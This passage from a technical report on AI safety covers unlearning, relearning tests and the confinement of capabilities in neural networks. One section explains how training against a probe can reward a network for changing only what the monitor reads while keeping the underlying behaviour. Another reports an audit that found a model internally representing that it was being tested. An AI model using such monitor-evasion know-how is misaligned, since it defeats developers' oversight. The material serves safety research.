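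Testing components on the data used to choose them exaggerates their effect. Suppose a layer has six heads, and researchers ablate all 15 pairs on 50 cases. If each pair's effect has a standard deviation of 6.32 points across cases, its average has a standard error of 0.89 points. Even if no pair had a real effect, the largest of 15 independent measurements would average about 1.6 points, more than Kerce's Winograd effect. On new data, the chosen pair's effect would average zero. Kerce chose heads by their attention patterns, which avoids this particular bias.

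The second dataset should also differ in form. Deeb and Roger, for example, removed facts using plain sentences and tested for them with multiple-choice questions.

Even after a large drop in the target ability, much of it may remain. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model had already learned into removable experts, which are separate modules of the model. After the researchers removed those experts, the rest of the model still scored 64.3 per cent on a test where guessing gives 25. With gradient masking alone it scored 68.4 per cent, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the other experts but doesn't remove what they already hold. The method has a later cleanup stage, so 64.3 per cent is not its final result, but it shows how much knowledge was still outside the removable experts.

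Average loss can also exaggerate how much an ablation removes. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a loss of 2. If an ablation raises the loss on one token to 102 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises to 3, even though the model predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before. In their bilingual models, Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by fitting a correction to each word's score after the deletion, before measuring the loss. In their Wikipedia model, they checked individual tokens and found that the loss had risen across biology text generally.

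Ablation alone also doesn't show that a component distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives formulas that separate how much a component contributes from how much its contribution differs between inputs. If a component adds 5 to a refusal score on a harmful request and 4 on a harmless one, removing it on the harmless request lowers the score by 4. Replacing its activity there with its activity from the harmful request raises the score by only 1. Most of the ablation's effect therefore comes from a contribution the component makes on both requests, so swapping activity between inputs is worth doing as well.

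To find likely backups for the joint ablation, researchers can ablate the chosen components and then rank the rest again. They can't predict the joint effect by adding up the separate effects. Khemais derives an exact expression for the difference between the joint effect and that sum when the ablated components are in different layers, but one term in it has no useful upper limit yet. Three of five examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a measurable interaction. The joint ablation also needs its own control, in which researchers ablate the chosen components plus a random set the same size as the backups.

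### How much fine-tuning brings back

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has removed that fact, the weights it leaves behind should not be predictably different from those it would have left had the true answer been 1949. They test this as follows:

1. Collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into two sets, T and V.
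2. Apply the unlearning method to both sets.
3. Fine-tune the resulting model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Learning T can't teach the model V, so any accuracy it regains on V must come from information still in the weights. With Llama 3 8B, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157, trying several learning rates. For facts learned in pretraining, all three unlearning methods they tested, including RMU, had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent:

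recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 75 per cent on four-option questions, a model that answered at random would still have a recovery rate of about 33 per cent. A model with a recovery rate of 88 per cent would score 66 per cent and so keep 82 per cent of the original's advantage over guessing. The correction is small here but matters when recovery is low.

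Another of their experiments shows how knowledge can survive below the layers that suppress it. They taught a model made-up birthdays while the second half of its layers was frozen, so the new facts had to go into the first half. They then froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 98 per cent to 35, but fine-tuning on some of those facts quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83. The fine-tuning wasn't teaching the answers, because a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same fine-tuning.

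The test has limits. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on some facts might not uncover the others. Two of the three methods also had recovery rates below 35 per cent, close to what guessing would give, on birthdays that the whole model had learned by ordinary fine-tuning. Tests on recently taught facts can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Skills such as programming don't divide into independent facts, so the alternative is to measure how much training it takes to bring them back. A network trained on filtered data can provide the reliable baseline that Deeb and Roger say relearning time lacks. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology until their loss matched that of a model with no biology removed.

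| How the biology was kept out or removed | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out neighbouring subjects too | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

By this measure, relearning those subjects took as much training after masking as it did for a model that had never been shown them, and about a seventh as much after RMU. This is the best evidence so far that training can put knowledge in a part of the network that can be removed, although the model had only 254 million parameters.

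Developers also need to test whether harmless fine-tuning brings the content back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Ideally, a model retrained without the content would not recover it, so that model is the right control here too. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that later training on unrelated material changed the weights almost entirely along the same line as the erasure had, so the later training seems to have largely reversed the erasure.

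### When the training signal is also the monitor

A monitor becomes less trustworthy if training also rewards the network for a particular reading on it. Suppose a model's behaviour depends on its hidden state h through v · h, while a probe reads w · h, with v and w both of length 1. The smallest change in h that lowers the probe's reading by d changes the behaviour by

d × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and w. If the cosine is 0.1, lowering the reading by 5 changes the behaviour by only 0.5. Real training changes weights instead of moving h directly, and it can change the behaviour too. But if the behaviour also earns a reward, the network has a reason to keep it and change only what the probe sees.

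The image classifiers above have the same problem at the output. Training penalized one signal, and the network could reduce the penalty by changing the readout while leaving the underlying features mostly unchanged.

A per-layer loss that trains a network to make harmfulness readable rewards accurate detection, but if the network writes a flag that only the readout uses, the flag could stop matching the behaviour after later training or on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can test whether the behaviour depends on the flag by changing the flag and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

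It also helps to keep a second monitor that reads a different layer, is fitted to different examples and never contributes to a loss. Developers should not use its readings to choose between training runs, because repeated selection, like a loss, favours networks that score as safe on the monitor. GRAFT's monitor never changes the reward, which also reduces the risk.

### Costs for a deployer

A network could pass all seven tests and still be a poor choice for deployment, because the full model may be worse than an ordinary one. The language model trained with a loss at random depths had about 7 per cent higher perplexity than a separately trained model, though its nested design may explain part of the gap. A deployer should compare the network with the best ordinary model available for the same compute. The comparison should include hard tasks, because some of LayerSkip's exam scores fell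 even though its perplexity stayed stable.

Less redundancy makes dangerous knowledge easier to delete, but it also makes refusal more fragile. Pruning, compression or ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally damage the only part of the model that produces refusals. Before release, a deployer can apply each planned modification to the confined model and its control, then count how often each model still refuses.

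Most of the evidence comes from small models. The direct comparison of attention heads with and without per-layer losses used six-layer networks. Shilov and colleagues found that less unwanted knowledge leaked out of the reserved part as their models grew, but the models in that comparison had only 8 to 64 million parameters. The full procedure also takes a lot of compute at larger sizes, because training four seeds each of the confined network, its control and a network trained on filtered data requires twelve runs. For a leading model, a developer could realistically run only the later tests on the finished network and would have to rely on smaller models for the rest.

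Developers already have tools for reading the internal activity of ordinary models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention it. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

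Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activity has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

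Confinement might make monitors that read hidden states more reliable by giving them a fixed place to read, but nobody has shown this in a large model. A developer who only wants to monitor a model can already use such monitors without retraining the model or accepting lower quality. The case for confinement is stronger when the aim is to delete a capability, because reading a hidden state leaves the capability in the weights.
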